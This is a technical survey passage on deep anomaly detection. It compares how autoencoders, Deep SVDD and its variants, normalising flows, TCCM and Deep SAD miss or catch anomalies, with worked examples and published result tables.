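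An autoencoder can favor variation shared by all its training data over larger variation within each class. Suppose a factory photographs three products equally often. Brightness varies in all the pictures, with variance 1, and each product also has its own feature that varies with variance 2. Each of these features varies in only a third of the pictures, so its variance over the whole collection is 2/3. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code keeps the direction with the largest overall variance, which is brightness, although the other feature varies more within each product. Adding more products further lowers the overall variance of each product's feature.

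Loss of detail can even reverse the ranking. Yamaç and colleagues scored sharp and blurred video frames with a variational autoencoder, which also pushes its codes towards a simple distribution. They measured reconstruction quality in decibels, where a gain of 10 means a tenfold smaller squared error. The network averaged 27.59 decibels on sharp frames and 37.01 on the most blurred ones, so its error on the blurred frames was roughly a ninth as large. AUC-ROC was 0.035, meaning the detector almost always ranked blurred frames as more normal than sharp ones. The network discards fine detail, and blurred frames have little of it. Yamaç and colleagues used a pretrained component of the image generator Stable Diffusion without training it on their own data, so the result may not apply to other variational autoencoders.

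Their plain autoencoder had the opposite fault. It reconstructed the most blurred frames almost as well as the sharp ones (62.72 versus 63.04 decibels), and its AUC-ROC was 0.572.

### Replacing the code with stored examples

One repair is to keep the decoder from receiving an anomaly's code. *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) does this by putting a memory between the encoder and the decoder. The memory holds N vectors that become typical codes of normal data during training. The network compares an input's code with each vector and converts the similarities into weights that add up to 1. It then sets small weights to zero, rescales the rest and gives the decoder the weighted average of the remaining vectors.

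With four stored vectors, the weights might be 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A cut-off of 0.25 leaves only 0.5 and 0.3, which are rescaled to 0.625 and 0.375 so that they sum to 1. Without the cut-off, a mixture of many stored vectors could still come close to the code of an anomaly. In one demonstration, a memory network trained on 5s turned a 9 into a 5 of similar shape, which produced a large reconstruction error.

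The gains were modest. Average AUC-ROC on one-class tasks rose from 0.962 to 0.975 for MNIST and from 0.571 to 0.609 for CIFAR-10. On video of a pedestrian walkway, where bicycles and vehicles are the anomalies, it rose from 0.917 to 0.941. Penalising large values in an ordinary autoencoder's code achieved about half of that last gain, reaching 0.929. Yoon and colleagues object that the memory also limits how well the network can reconstruct new normal inputs.

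### Adding a distance to the score

Denouden and colleagues left the autoencoder alone and changed the score to

α · D(x) + β · ℓ(x),

where ℓ(x) is the reconstruction error and D(x) is the Mahalanobis distance from the input's code to the average code of the training data, which is the distance measured in units of the data's spread in each direction. The weights α and β put the two terms on the same scale, and both come from normal data alone. If the gauges' training data are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), with codes 1, 2 and 3, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. The reading (100, 100) still has no reconstruction error, but its code is 98 standard deviations from the mean.

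On the one-class MNIST tasks, the combined score lowered FPR95, the share of anomalies wrongly accepted, for eight of the ten digits. The average over all ten fell from 0.418 to 0.308, but FPR95 for the digit 5 rose from 0.272 to 0.656.

They had picked the code size at which plain reconstruction error detected the anomalies best, which favours the baseline. At other sizes, the added distance often helped much more. With 2 as the normal digit, the combined score had an AUC-ROC between 0.929 and 0.938 for codes of 8 to 64 numbers, while reconstruction error alone ranged from 0.696 to 0.827. Adding the distance makes the choice of code size less critical, although it doesn't make a code with hundreds of numbers work well.

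The distance to a single mean does not help detect anomalies whose codes fall between clusters of normal data. If half the nuts have codes near 0 and half near 3, the mean is 1.5, so a nut exactly between the two sizes, with a code of 1.5, has a distance of zero. Denouden and colleagues used a single digit as normal data in each experiment and left normal data with several classes for later work.

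Šmídl and colleagues combined the same two kinds of evidence differently, multiplying a likelihood based on the reconstruction error by the probability density of the input's code, with a correction for how much the decoder stretches space around that code. The density can have several peaks, so it can be low in the gaps between them. They compared this score with reconstruction error on ten tabular datasets, training up to 280 versions of the network for each split of the data. Their score did better than reconstruction error on all ten datasets when they chose the best version using labelled anomalies, and on nine when they chose it without labels.

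### Raising the error where there are no data

Another group of repairs trains the autoencoder to reconstruct badly outside the normal data. The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues does so by turning reconstruction error into a probability density,

p(x) = exp(−ℓ(x)/T) / Ω,

where T is a constant and Ω is the total of exp(−ℓ(x)/T) over all possible inputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Inputs with low error have high density. The linear autoencoder for the gauges doesn't fit this formula, because its error is zero along an endless line and Ω would be infinite. For any valid density, low error in one place uses up probability that training could have given to the normal data.

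Training maximises the probability of the normal data. Each step lowers the reconstruction error on normal inputs and raises it on inputs sampled from the model's own density. If the network reconstructs an anomaly well, the model assigns it a high density, so it should appear among the samples, and training will then raise its error.

This only works if the samples reach the low-error areas. A common shortcut starts sampling at training inputs and takes a few random steps towards lower error, but these steps rarely reach an area across a gap. Yoon and colleagues start from the decoder's own outputs instead, because well-reconstructed inputs tend to be near them. On the test with one missing digit, the shortcut gave an average AUC-ROC of 0.679, about the same as the plain autoencoder's 0.677. Starting from the decoder's outputs gave 0.955.

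| Normal data | Anomalies | Plain autoencoder | Normalised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine digits | The digit 1 | 0.131 | 0.919 |
| Nine digits | The digit 9 | 0.537 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.175 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Plain grey images | 0.006 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Faces | 0.655 | 0.887 |

These are the largest improvements from any of the repairs, and they cover exactly the cases where plain autoencoders did worst. Yoon and colleagues chose settings using plain grey images as anomalies for the digits and MNIST digits as anomalies for the photographs. These differed in kind from the test anomalies, which therefore didn't influence the choice directly, but the method still had some help that a user with only normal data would lack. Sampling during training also adds a good deal of computation.

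### Push-pull training

Yamaç and colleagues create the unwanted inputs by damaging normal ones. Let s be a normal input, s̃ a damaged copy of it and ŝ the network's reconstruction of the damaged copy. To the usual reconstruction loss they add

d(ŝ, s) + max{0, α·d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃)},

where d is a distance and α sets a margin. The first term pulls the output towards the undamaged input, and the second pushes it away from the damaged one. With α = 0, only the pull remains, and the method becomes a denoising autoencoder.

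For the gauge reading (2, 2), a damaged copy (2, 3) and α = 1, a network that copies the damaged reading has a loss of 1 + 1 = 2. One that averages the damaged copy's two values and outputs (2.5, 2.5) has a loss of 0.71 + 0.29 = 1, and one that restores (2, 2) has a loss of 0. Training does not constrain the output at (100, 100) unless some of the damaged copies lie in that direction. Yamaç and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods that the damage reaches.

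They also train a second autoencoder on the codes of the first, again with push-pull, which can catch anomalies that the first one reconstructs well. With 4, 5 and 7 as normal digits and thresholds that gave about 5% false alarms in total, the error on the image flagged 12% of the 1s, while the change that the second network made to the code flagged 58%. The first network's codes therefore still carried enough information to detect many 1s. For the digit 9, both signals missed 87% of the images.

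On the one-class tasks, push-pull raised average AUC-ROC as follows.

| Data | Plain autoencoder | Pull only | Push and pull | With the second autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7% | 98.5% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.0% | 69.3% | 71.3% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 65.4% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 68.9% |

Learning to undo damage alone produced most of the gain on MNIST, while the push accounted for most of the smaller gain on CIFAR-10. Methods that train a network to recognise or undo image transformations reached nearly 79% on CIFAR-100, so scoring by pixel differences still limited performance there.

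Yamaç and colleagues used validation data containing anomalies to choose α and the checkpoints for all these one-class results. They chose the plain autoencoder's checkpoints the same way, so the comparison between columns is reasonably fair.

### Sixteen kinds of damaged photograph

Push-pull helped most in detecting low-quality photographs. Yamaç and colleagues trained their networks on 8,693 clean images for a fixed 250,000 steps. The damaged copies had artificial blur, noise, rescaling and compression, but no rain or underwater haze. The table gives average AUC-ROC over 16 tests.

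| Damage (number of tests) | Plain autoencoder | Pretrained variational autoencoder | Push-pull | Push-pull with a second autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (1) | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Blur (7) | 0.568 | 0.133 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Rain (5) | 0.440 | 0.791 | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| Underwater (3) | 0.295 | 0.449 | 0.967 | 0.985 |
| All 16 | 0.504 | 0.452 | 0.929 | 0.941 |

Push-pull lowered the network's reconstruction quality on clean video frames from 63.04 to 43.42 decibels. Quality fell much more on the most blurred frames, to 30.51 decibels, and the detector relies on that difference.

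Part of the improvement may come from the choice of clean images. In the rain and underwater tests, the clean images came from a separate collection of very high-resolution photographs, so the detector could also have been picking up differences between collections. On one set of blurred photographs, push-pull scored 0.947 when the normal images were sharp versions of the same scenes and 0.998 when they came from the high-resolution collection. Seven of the 16 tests compare each damaged image with its own clean version, and their average still rose from 0.687 to 0.890.

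Push-pull did worse than the plain autoencoder in one test, the mildest level of blur, where it scored 0.608 against 0.727.

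## Whether training on distance discards the signal

An autoencoder misses anomalies when it learns to reproduce more than normal data. A network trained to minimise distance to a centre can miss them because it discards too much. Its loss falls whenever it discards a feature that varies among normal inputs, even if that feature would have revealed an anomaly. In the extreme case, called collapse, it maps every input to the centre. Ruff and colleagues analysed collapse in the paper that introduced Deep SVDD, and later methods try to prevent it without the restrictions they proposed.

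### Three routes to collapse

One-Class Deep SVDD trains a network to minimise the average squared distance between its outputs and a centre c. A network that outputs c for every input reduces this distance to zero, the lowest possible value. Ruff and colleagues prove that three design choices make such a network possible.

The first is a centre that training can move. If every weight in the network is zero, the output is the same vector c₀ for every input. Training can move the centre c to c₀, which makes all distances zero. The weight penalty is also zero, so no other solution has a lower loss. In a ReLU network without bias terms, c₀ is the zero vector, so a fixed centre must not be zero either.

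The second is a bias term in any hidden layer. Such a layer computes σ(Wz + b), where z is its input, b is the bias and σ is the activation function. If W is zero, the layer outputs σ(b) whatever the input. The network's output is then also constant, and training can choose b and the later weights to make it equal the centre c, even when c is fixed. The proof ignores the small weight penalty.

The third is an activation function with a nonzero bound, such as a sigmoid, whose output approaches 1 for large inputs. Suppose average brightness is at least 0.2 in every picture of a nut. If a unit multiplies brightness by 100 before applying the sigmoid, the sigmoid's input is at least 20, and its output is within a few billionths of 1 for every picture. The next layer can use this nearly constant output as a bias term, so the second proof applies again. ReLU units also have a lower bound, but it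 is 0, so they can't provide a bias term in this way.

The resulting rules are to fix the centre away from c₀, remove all bias terms, and use activation functions that are unbounded or bounded only by 0. Removing bias terms restricts the network, because they let training set the level at which each unit responds. Without them, doubling every pixel value doubles the output of a plain ReLU network, and an entirely black picture maps to the zero vector whatever the network has learned. The rules also exclude many standard architectures.

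### Losing one direction

A network can obey all three rules and still lose information. Suppose a machine has two sensors. In normal operation the first always reads 1, and the second reads t, which varies evenly between −1 and 1. The network has one output, φ(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with no bias, and the centre is fixed at 1. The average loss is

(w₁ − 1)² + w₂²/3,

because t averages 0 and t² averages 1/3. The loss is zero at w = (1, 0), so the trained network reads the first sensor and ignores the second. The constant reading of the first sensor does the work of a bias term.

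This is milder than collapse, because the reading (3, 0) still scores (3 − 1)² = 4. But (1, 100) scores 0, the same as normal operation. The weight penalty doesn't prevent this, since it is also smallest at w₂ = 0.

Principal component analysis has the same limitation. Normal readings vary only along t, so with one component it keeps that direction and reconstructs (x₁, x₂) as (1, x₂). Its squared error, (x₁ − 1)², equals the distance score for every input. The distance network discards t and the reconstruction copies it, so t affects neither score. This would avoid false alarms if t is room temperature, but it could be disastrous if t is the pressure in a boiler. The normal readings alone don't show whether t is safe to ignore.

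Ghafourian, Shui and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted collapse regularized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, analyze a linear network trained only to make its outputs small, using very small training steps on data with mean zero. They prove that the network's response to a direction in which the data have variance v shrinks in proportion to e^(−vs), where s is the training time. With variances of 4 and 1, the responses fall to 2% and 37% of their starting values by s = 1. Distance training therefore first suppresses the network's response to the directions in which normal data vary most, and stopping early preserves some of its response to the other directions.

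Besides ignoring a direction, a nonlinear network can rank anomalies as more normal than typical data. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues, 2025) constructs a function that places each input x at distance 1/(α‖x‖) from the centre, so inputs farther from the data mean land closer to the centre. If normal data follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, with d above 2, the Deep SVDD loss is 1/(α²(d − 2)). With d = 10 and α = 10, the loss is 0.00125, close to the minimum of zero. A typical input at distance 3 from the mean has a score (squared distance from the centre) of 0.0011, while an extreme one at distance 30 scores 0.00001. The loss therefore allows a complete reversal of the ranking, although the construction doesn't show that training would find such a function.

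They also trained Deep SVDD on a mixture of two Gaussian distributions in 2 to 128 dimensions and found no consistent relation between distance to the centre and the true density. However, they picked the network with the lowest validation loss, a criterion that favours networks that have shrunk all distances the most.

### Keeping the representation spread out

In *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) restored the bias terms and added one of two penalties to the loss.

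The noise penalty adds a linear layer that is trained to predict random yes-or-no labels from the representation. Training draws new labels for every input at every step, so the best prediction is always a probability of one half, which a collapsed network can also give. The penalty therefore doesn't make collapse a worse solution, and any benefit has to come from the random disturbance during training.

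The variance penalty is max{0, d − v}, where v is the variance of the representation across a batch of inputs, averaged over its coordinates. It penalises collapse if the threshold d is large enough. Chong and colleagues started d at 0.1 and divided it by 10 every three passes through the data, so by the end of 30 passes it was 10⁻¹⁰, which requires almost no spread. In preliminary tests, a fixed threshold had prevented collapse but severely hindered learning useful features.

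The experiments started from a pretrained image network. In some tests the anomalies were copies of normal pictures with random coloured strokes drawn on them. The table gives AUC-ROC for the One-Class version.

| Version of Deep SVDD | CIFAR-10, one class normal | CIFAR-10, strokes | VOC2012 photographs, thick strokes | WikiArt paintings, thick strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no bias terms | 67.9% | 85.7% | 70.2% | 84.0% |
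| Bias terms, no penalty | 67.7% | 85.1% | 76.5% | 83.4% |
| Bias terms and noise penalty | 68.6% | 91.3% | 78.8% | 84.2% |
| Bias terms and variance penalty | 67.6% | 86.0% | 80.8% | 78.5% |

Restoring the bias terms without any protection against collapse hardly changed three of the four results and improved the fourth, so the predicted collapse did little harm here. The training made collapse easy to avoid, though. Chong and colleagues used a low learning rate and kept the version of each network that did best on validation data containing anomalies, so they could select a version from before any collapse.

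At learning rates 10 and 100 times higher, the standard network and both penalised versions collapsed to a single point, so following the architectural rules was not enough to prevent collapse in practice. The noise penalty did reduce the drop in detection performance. When the anomalies were VOC2012 photographs cut into 64 shuffled blocks, the best AUC-ROC before collapse fell from 76.1% at the lowest learning rate to 58.0% at the highest for the standard soft-boundary network, and from 78.4% to 65.4% with the noise penalty.

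Orthogonal hypersphere compression projects the representation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and equally spread across the training data, and then fits the sphere. This corrects the scores in the example where sound nuts lie along a thin strip and a defect at (0, 0.5) scored lower than a sound nut at (0.9, 0). If sound nuts have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05 on the two coordinates, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives the defect a score of 100 and the sound nut 3.24. Rescaling can't recover information from a sensor that the network no longer uses, like the second one in the machine example.

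### Adding reconstruction to the distance

Reconstruction gives the network a reason to keep information. Hojjati and Armanfard (2021), in *DASVDD*, train an autoencoder and use the same quantity as loss and anomaly score,

‖x − x̂‖² + γ‖z − c‖²,

where x̂ is the reconstruction, z is the code and γ sets the weight of the distance. Because collapsed codes would make the reconstruction error large, Hojjati and Armanfard keep the bias terms and train the centre too, using 90% of each batch to update the network and the rest to update the centre.

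The combined score can also cover the blind spot in the machine example. An autoencoder with a one-number code must encode t to reconstruct normal readings. If the code is t itself and the centre is 0, the reading (1, 100) still has no reconstruction error, but the distance term adds 10,000γ to the score.

Ghafourian and colleagues point out that the encoder can shrink the distance term by scaling its codes down. If it divides t by 1,000 and the decoder multiplies by 1,000, the reconstruction is unchanged, but the distance term for (1, 100) falls to 0.01γ. This is still larger than the term for any normal reading, but small errors in reconstructing real data could easily hide the difference. A penalty on the weights limits this scaling, because the decoder needs large weights to undo it.

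Before training, Hojjati and Armanfard set γ, the weight on the distance, to the average ratio of reconstruction error to distance in randomly initialised networks. This needs no anomalous examples. The value ranged from 0.28 for small pictures of clothes to 714 for tabular medical records. When they raised γ to 1,000 with CIFAR-10 ships as normal data, so that the distance dominated, AUC-ROC dropped considerably. The table shows average AUC-ROC over ten runs.

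| Data | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD | DASVDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 91.9% | 94.8% | 97.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothes | 80.9% | 84.8% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 63.7% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
| Speech recordings | 61.3% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| Diabetes records | 57.0% | 55.2% | 72.2% |

The comparison with the autoencoder is cleaner than the one with Deep SVDD because the autoencoder has the same architecture as DASVDD, and the combined method beat it on all five datasets. The Deep SVDD averages for digits and photographs match those in the 2018 paper, which used convolutional networks, while DASVDD used fully connected ones. Some of the gains also look smaller next to classical methods, since a one-class support vector machine scored 90.7% on the clothes, within two points of DASVDD.

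Ghafourian and colleagues reached nearly the same method by starting with an autoencoder and adding β‖z‖, the length of the code, to both the loss and the score. This makes the origin the centre. On the one-class digit tasks, average AUC-ROC rose from 94.7% to 98.4%. About two fifths of the gain came from the digit 8, whose AUC-ROC rose from 82.9% to 97.3%. They chose β, the code size and the final version of each network by performance on a validation set, so a factory with no known defects to validate on might gain less.

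In their analysis, the two terms complement each other because reconstruction favours high-variance directions, which the penalty on the code shrinks fastest. In a two-dimensional test with variances of 4 and 1 and a one-number code, the plain autoencoder's error did not change along the high-variance direction. With a suitable β, the code kept some information about both directions, and the score followed the shape of the normal data much more closely.

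### Generating anomalies close to normal data

DROCC (Goyal and colleagues, 2020) discourages collapse by training a classifier to separate normal data from generated anomalies. A network that maps every input to the same point cannot separate them, so its loss is high. According to *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), DROCC assumes that normal data lie near a low-dimensional surface and that the training set covers this surface well. Any point outside small balls around the training inputs then counts as an anomaly, and DROCC generates its anomalies from this region.

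In the machine example, if the balls have radius 0.2, the reading (1, 1.3) lies outside all of them and can serve as a generated anomaly. Training on such points encourages the classifier to use the second sensor, which the distance loss did not do. The classifier also needs a nonlinear boundary, because readings both above and below the normal range are anomalous. But if all the generated points lie near the data, training does not determine the score at (1, 100).

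DROCC also depends on choosing a sensible radius. If the balls are too small, normal inputs between the training examples count as anomalies, and if they are too large, the generated points miss subtle defects. Li and colleagues note that training alternates between searching for the hardest anomalies and teaching the classifier to reject them, and that this kind of optimisation can be unstable.

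### Networks that cannot collapse

A normalising flow is an invertible network that transforms data into a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. Because each output corresponds to exactly one input, the network can't map two inputs to the same point. It also provides a probability density for every input,

p(x) = |det J(x)| · p_B(φ(x)),

where p_B is the density of the simple distribution and the determinant |det J(x)| measures how much the network stretches volume around x. In a uniformly scaling flow, the stretching is the same everywhere.

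Abu Zaid and colleagues show that training such a flow amounts to Deep SVDD with a different penalty. If the simple distribution is a Gaussian centred at c with variance ½ in each direction, then maximising the probability of the training data means minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − ln |det J|.

The first term is the One-Class Deep SVDD loss. The second replaces the weight penalty and grows without bound as the network maps the data into an ever smaller volume.

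In one dimension, suppose the network multiplies data with mean zero and variance v by a number a, and the centre is 0. The distance term is a²v, which is smallest at a = 0, where the network maps every input to the centre. Adding −ln a moves the minimum to a² = 1/(2v), so the network stretches directions with little variation and shrinks those with a lot, but never to zero.

If the first sensor in the machine example has noise with variance 0.01 and the flow treats the two sensors separately, the flow multiplies the first sensor's squared deviations by 50 and the second's by 1.5.

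| Reading | Score of the linear distance network | Score of the flow |
|---|---|---|
| Normal readings, on average | 0.01 | 1 |
| (1.5, 0) | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| (1, 100) | 0 | 15,000 |

Without the noise, the first sensor would have no variance, and training would stretch that direction without limit. Abu Zaid and colleagues call this problem exploding determinants and counter it with a penalty that keeps the amount of stretching near 1.

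Because the stretching is constant, the model always assigns a higher density to inputs closer to the centre. This rules out the reversed ranking described above, provided the model's density is accurate. Like other density scores, the score still flags rare but harmless inputs. The flow must also output as many numbers as it takes in, so it can't compress. Abu Zaid and colleagues note that flows trained on raw pixels tend to learn generic low-level patterns, and that flows work much better on features from a pretrained network.

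They tested the idea by replacing the layers of three flow-based inspection detectors with uniformly scaling ones, keeping the original settings. The table gives the mean image-level AUC-ROC over three runs, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

| Detector and data | Original flow | Uniformly scaling flow |
|---|---|---|
| FastFlow, MVTec AD | 91.3% (1.5) | 91.0% (0.9) |
| U-Flow, MVTec AD | 92.7% (4.6) | 94.5% (0.6) |
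| CFlow, MVTec AD | 72.5% (12.8) | 90.8% (1.1) |
| FastFlow, VisA | 88.0% (1.7) | 87.7% (0.6) |
| U-Flow, VisA | 84.6% (6.7) | 85.6% (0.6) |
| CFlow, VisA | 82.5% (8.3) | 88.4% (0.9) |

The clearest benefit is stability. On metal nuts, CFlow rose from 32.6%, with a standard deviation of 42.6 points, to 99.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Some products got worse, and FastFlow fell from 91.8% to 71.0% on cables. These tests compare one kind of flow with another and don't include Deep SVDD, so they don't measure how many defects ordinary distance training misses because it lacks the volume term.

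### Moving every point to the origin

Li and colleagues make collapse the goal. Flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity that carries points from one distribution to another. In their method, TCCM, the destination is a single point, the origin. For a normal input x and a random time t, the network f learns to output −x, the step that takes x straight to the origin. The anomaly score is

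‖f(x, 1) + x‖,

the distance from the origin after one step. All normal inputs should end up at the same place, but the network can't achieve that with a constant output, because it needs a different step for each input.

The formula is also a reconstruction error. If g(x) = −f(x, 1), the score is ‖x − g(x)‖, and training teaches g to reproduce normal inputs. Li and colleagues disagree with this reading, citing a comparison with an autoencoder that also receives the time as input. But they also found that the choice of time barely affected the results, and at a fixed time the two formulas are identical.

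TCCM therefore avoids Deep SVDD's collapse but not the autoencoder's identity shortcut. Two ReLU units can copy any number exactly, one for positive values and one for negative. TCCM's hidden layers have 256 units, enough to copy every input with up to 128 features, and most of the benchmark datasets have at most about 50. A network that copied its inputs exactly would have a perfect training loss and give every anomaly a score of 0, so the detector works only if training stops short of that solution. In the machine example, a linear version that fits the normal readings perfectly also gives (1, 100) a score of 0.

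Li and colleagues compared the method with 44 other detectors on 47 datasets from ADBench, training on normal data only, and it had the best average rank by both AUC-ROC (5.7) and AUC-PR (5.8). On the largest dataset, with 299,285 records of 500 features, it scored the data in 1.5 seconds, while the detector that ranked second overall, which compares each input with the training set, took 48,942 seconds. The method's accuracy fell as the share of anomalies in the training data rose.

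Li and colleagues also call the method provably robust. They prove that if changing the input by a distance δ changes the network's output by at most Lδ, then it changes the anomaly score by at most (L + 1)δ. The proof is correct. The score adds the input to the network's output, so the sum changes by at most δ + Lδ, and the length of a vector can't change by more than the vector does.

How much protection this gives depends on L. If an anomaly scores 5 and the threshold is 2, an attacker must lower its score by 3 to hide it, which requires moving the input by at least 3/(L + 1).

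| L | Smallest change that could hide the anomaly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0.3 |
| 99 | 0.03 |

The network's Lipschitz constant L can't be below 1 if the network reproduces normal inputs exactly, because any two outputs are then as far apart as their inputs. L is finite for every ReLU network, but it can be much larger than 1 because ordinary training does nothing to keep it small. Li and colleagues suggest limiting it by constraining the weights or penalising steep changes in the output.

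The same argument applies to the detectors TCCM competes with. An autoencoder's unsquared reconstruction error has the same bound, with L measured on the autoencoder, and the distance from a Deep SVDD representation to its centre changes by at most Lδ. The bound also doesn't guarantee that anomalies score high. A network that copies every input has L = 1, the smallest value possible for a perfect fit, and detects no anomalies. A small L also limits detection, because an anomaly at distance 0.1 from a normal input with a score of 0 can't score more than 0.1(L + 1), or 0.2 when L is 1.

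## Whether scores trained on known anomalies detect unknown ones

When the training data include labelled anomalies, a network cannot reach a perfect loss by copying every input or mapping every input to one point. But a factory that makes nuts can train only on defects it has already found, and the next bad batch may have a different one.

Pang and colleagues argue that DevNet can detect unknown anomalies. They say a few labelled anomalies are enough to teach the network a "high-level abstraction of normal behaviors", and any input that departs far enough from it gets a high score, whatever the cause. In an example they gave later, a detector trained on cables with a missing wire or cut insulation should also flag a bent wire, which an ordinary classifier would accept.

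Ruff and colleagues expect ordinary classifiers to recognise only anomalies similar to those in training. The same doubt applies to DevNet, since its loss has no term for inputs unlike both the normal data and the labelled anomalies. The scores of those inputs depend on how the network generalises.

### Wide nuts, narrow nuts and thick nuts

Suppose the factory measures each nut's width and thickness as deviations from the design, in tenths of a millimetre. Sound nuts lie near (0, 0), and every nut in the reject box is too wide, near (4, 0). A classifier can separate the two groups with the width deviation as its score and a threshold of 2. The table compares this score with two centre distances, one from the raw measurements and one from a representation a network might learn.

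| Nut | Width deviation | Squared distance to (0, 0) | Squared distance to 0 after the network computes max(0, width deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0), sound | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (4, 0), too wide, a known defect | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| (−4, 0), too narrow, a new defect | −4 | 16 | 0 |
| (0, 4), too thick, a new defect | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The classifier ranks the narrow nut as the most normal of the four, while a distance computed on the raw measurements responds to deviations in every direction. But Deep SAD measures distance in a learned representation. A single ReLU unit that responds only to excess width keeps sound nuts close to the centre and wide nuts far away, so it nearly minimizes the Deep SAD loss but still misses both new defects. Distance from the centre detects new defects only if the network preserves the features that reveal them.

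Labelled defects do help when a feature varies harmlessly. If the thickness of sound nuts varies by up to 5, a sound nut at (0, 5) has a squared distance of 25, more than the wide nut's 16. A score trained on the labels can learn that width matters more than thickness.

A classifier would learn what is normal if its training anomalies covered the whole input space. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of normal inputs, with density p(x), and artificial anomalies spread evenly over all possible inputs, with density u. The best classifier gives each input a probability of p(x)/(p(x) + u) of being normal, which ranks inputs exactly as p(x) does. But the number of anomalies needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of measurements. With ten values per measurement, covering two measurements takes 100 artificial anomalies, and covering the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 photograph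 takes 10³⁰⁷².

### One known class and eight new ones

Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SAD on anomaly classes absent from training. For each normal class, they drew labelled anomalies from only one of the other nine classes, then tested on all nine. Repeating this for every combination gave 90 runs per setting. They compared Deep SAD with a classifier that had the same kind of network and treated all unlabelled data as normal.

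The AUC-ROC figures combine the known class with the eight new ones, so part of any gain comes from the known class. Because the classes are about equally large, the last column can show the lowest average Deep SAD could have on the eight new classes, which is the average if it detected the known class perfectly. If it detected the known class less well, its average on the new classes would be higher. The results are for training sets with 5% labelled anomalies.

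| Data | Deep SVDD, no labels | Classifier | Deep SAD | Deep SAD on the new classes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.8% | 94.5% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.2% | 76.8% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.9% | 63.5% | 77.9% | 75.1% |

On CIFAR-10, labels from one class improved detection of the other eight by at least 14 points on average, which is evidence for generalisation. On Fashion-MNIST, the known class could account for the whole gain. The classifier did much worse on Fashion-MNIST than Deep SVDD, which used no labels. A kernel one-class support vector machine, also without labels, reached 92.8% on Fashion-MNIST, above Deep SAD, although Ruff and colleagues chose the machine's settings on part of the test data.

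Detection improved when the labelled anomalies came from more classes. Ruff and colleagues kept the labelled share at 5%, added 10% contamination and raised the number of known classes from one to five. Deep SAD improved from 71.8% to 80.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.2% to 97.3% on MNIST. The classifier came close to Deep SAD on MNIST, rising from 83.6% to 96.9%, but stayed at about 61% on CIFAR-10. Some of the improvement is automatic, because with five known classes more than half of the test anomalies are of a known kind.

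### Training on shirts or on sneakers

An average over new classes can also hide large losses on some of them. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, reported each class separately. In one experiment the normal data were 6,000 pictures of tops from Fashion-MNIST, and the labelled anomalies were 600 pictures of either shirts or sneakers. They set each threshold to reject 5% of normal pictures and measured recall, the share of anomalies caught, over 100 runs. They compared Deep SVDD with Deep SAD, and an autoencoder with a version also trained to reconstruct the labelled anomalies badly.

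| Test class | Deep SVDD, no labels | Deep SAD, shirts | Deep SAD, sneakers | Autoencoder, no labels | Autoencoder, shirts | Autoencoder, sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 12% | 72% | 13% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 19% | 84% | 21% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 15% | 92% | 16% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 11% | 20% | 11% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 70% | 52% | 84% |
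| Trouser | 32% | 7% | 31% | 59% | 7% | 58% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 82% | 46% | 100% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 74% | 47% | 100% |

Training on labelled shirts enabled Deep SAD to detect pullovers and coats, for which it had no labels, but made it miss most of the boots and sneakers that Deep SVDD detected without any labels. Average recall over the eight classes other than shirts barely changed, from 38% to 40%. The autoencoder's average went from 54% to 55%, with similar gains and losses on individual classes, so the bias affects reconstruction error as well as distance.

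Training on sneakers raised recall for other footwear and for bags, and left it about the same for everything else. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference between training on shirts and training on sneakers to how closely the labelled anomalies resemble normal data. Shirts look like tops, the normal class, so separating them requires large changes to the scores, which also affect other classes. Ye and colleagues measured similarity by the distance between images, which was 0.02 between tops and shirts and 0.13 between tops and sneakers.

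A higher threshold could cause this. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for tops, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for boots. The threshold that rejects 5% of tops is 1.33, and 99% of boots score above it. If training on shirts also raises the scores of the tops that look most like shirts, the standard deviation for tops might grow to 0.6. The threshold then rises to 1.99 and recall on boots falls to 52%, even though the boots' scores haven't changed.

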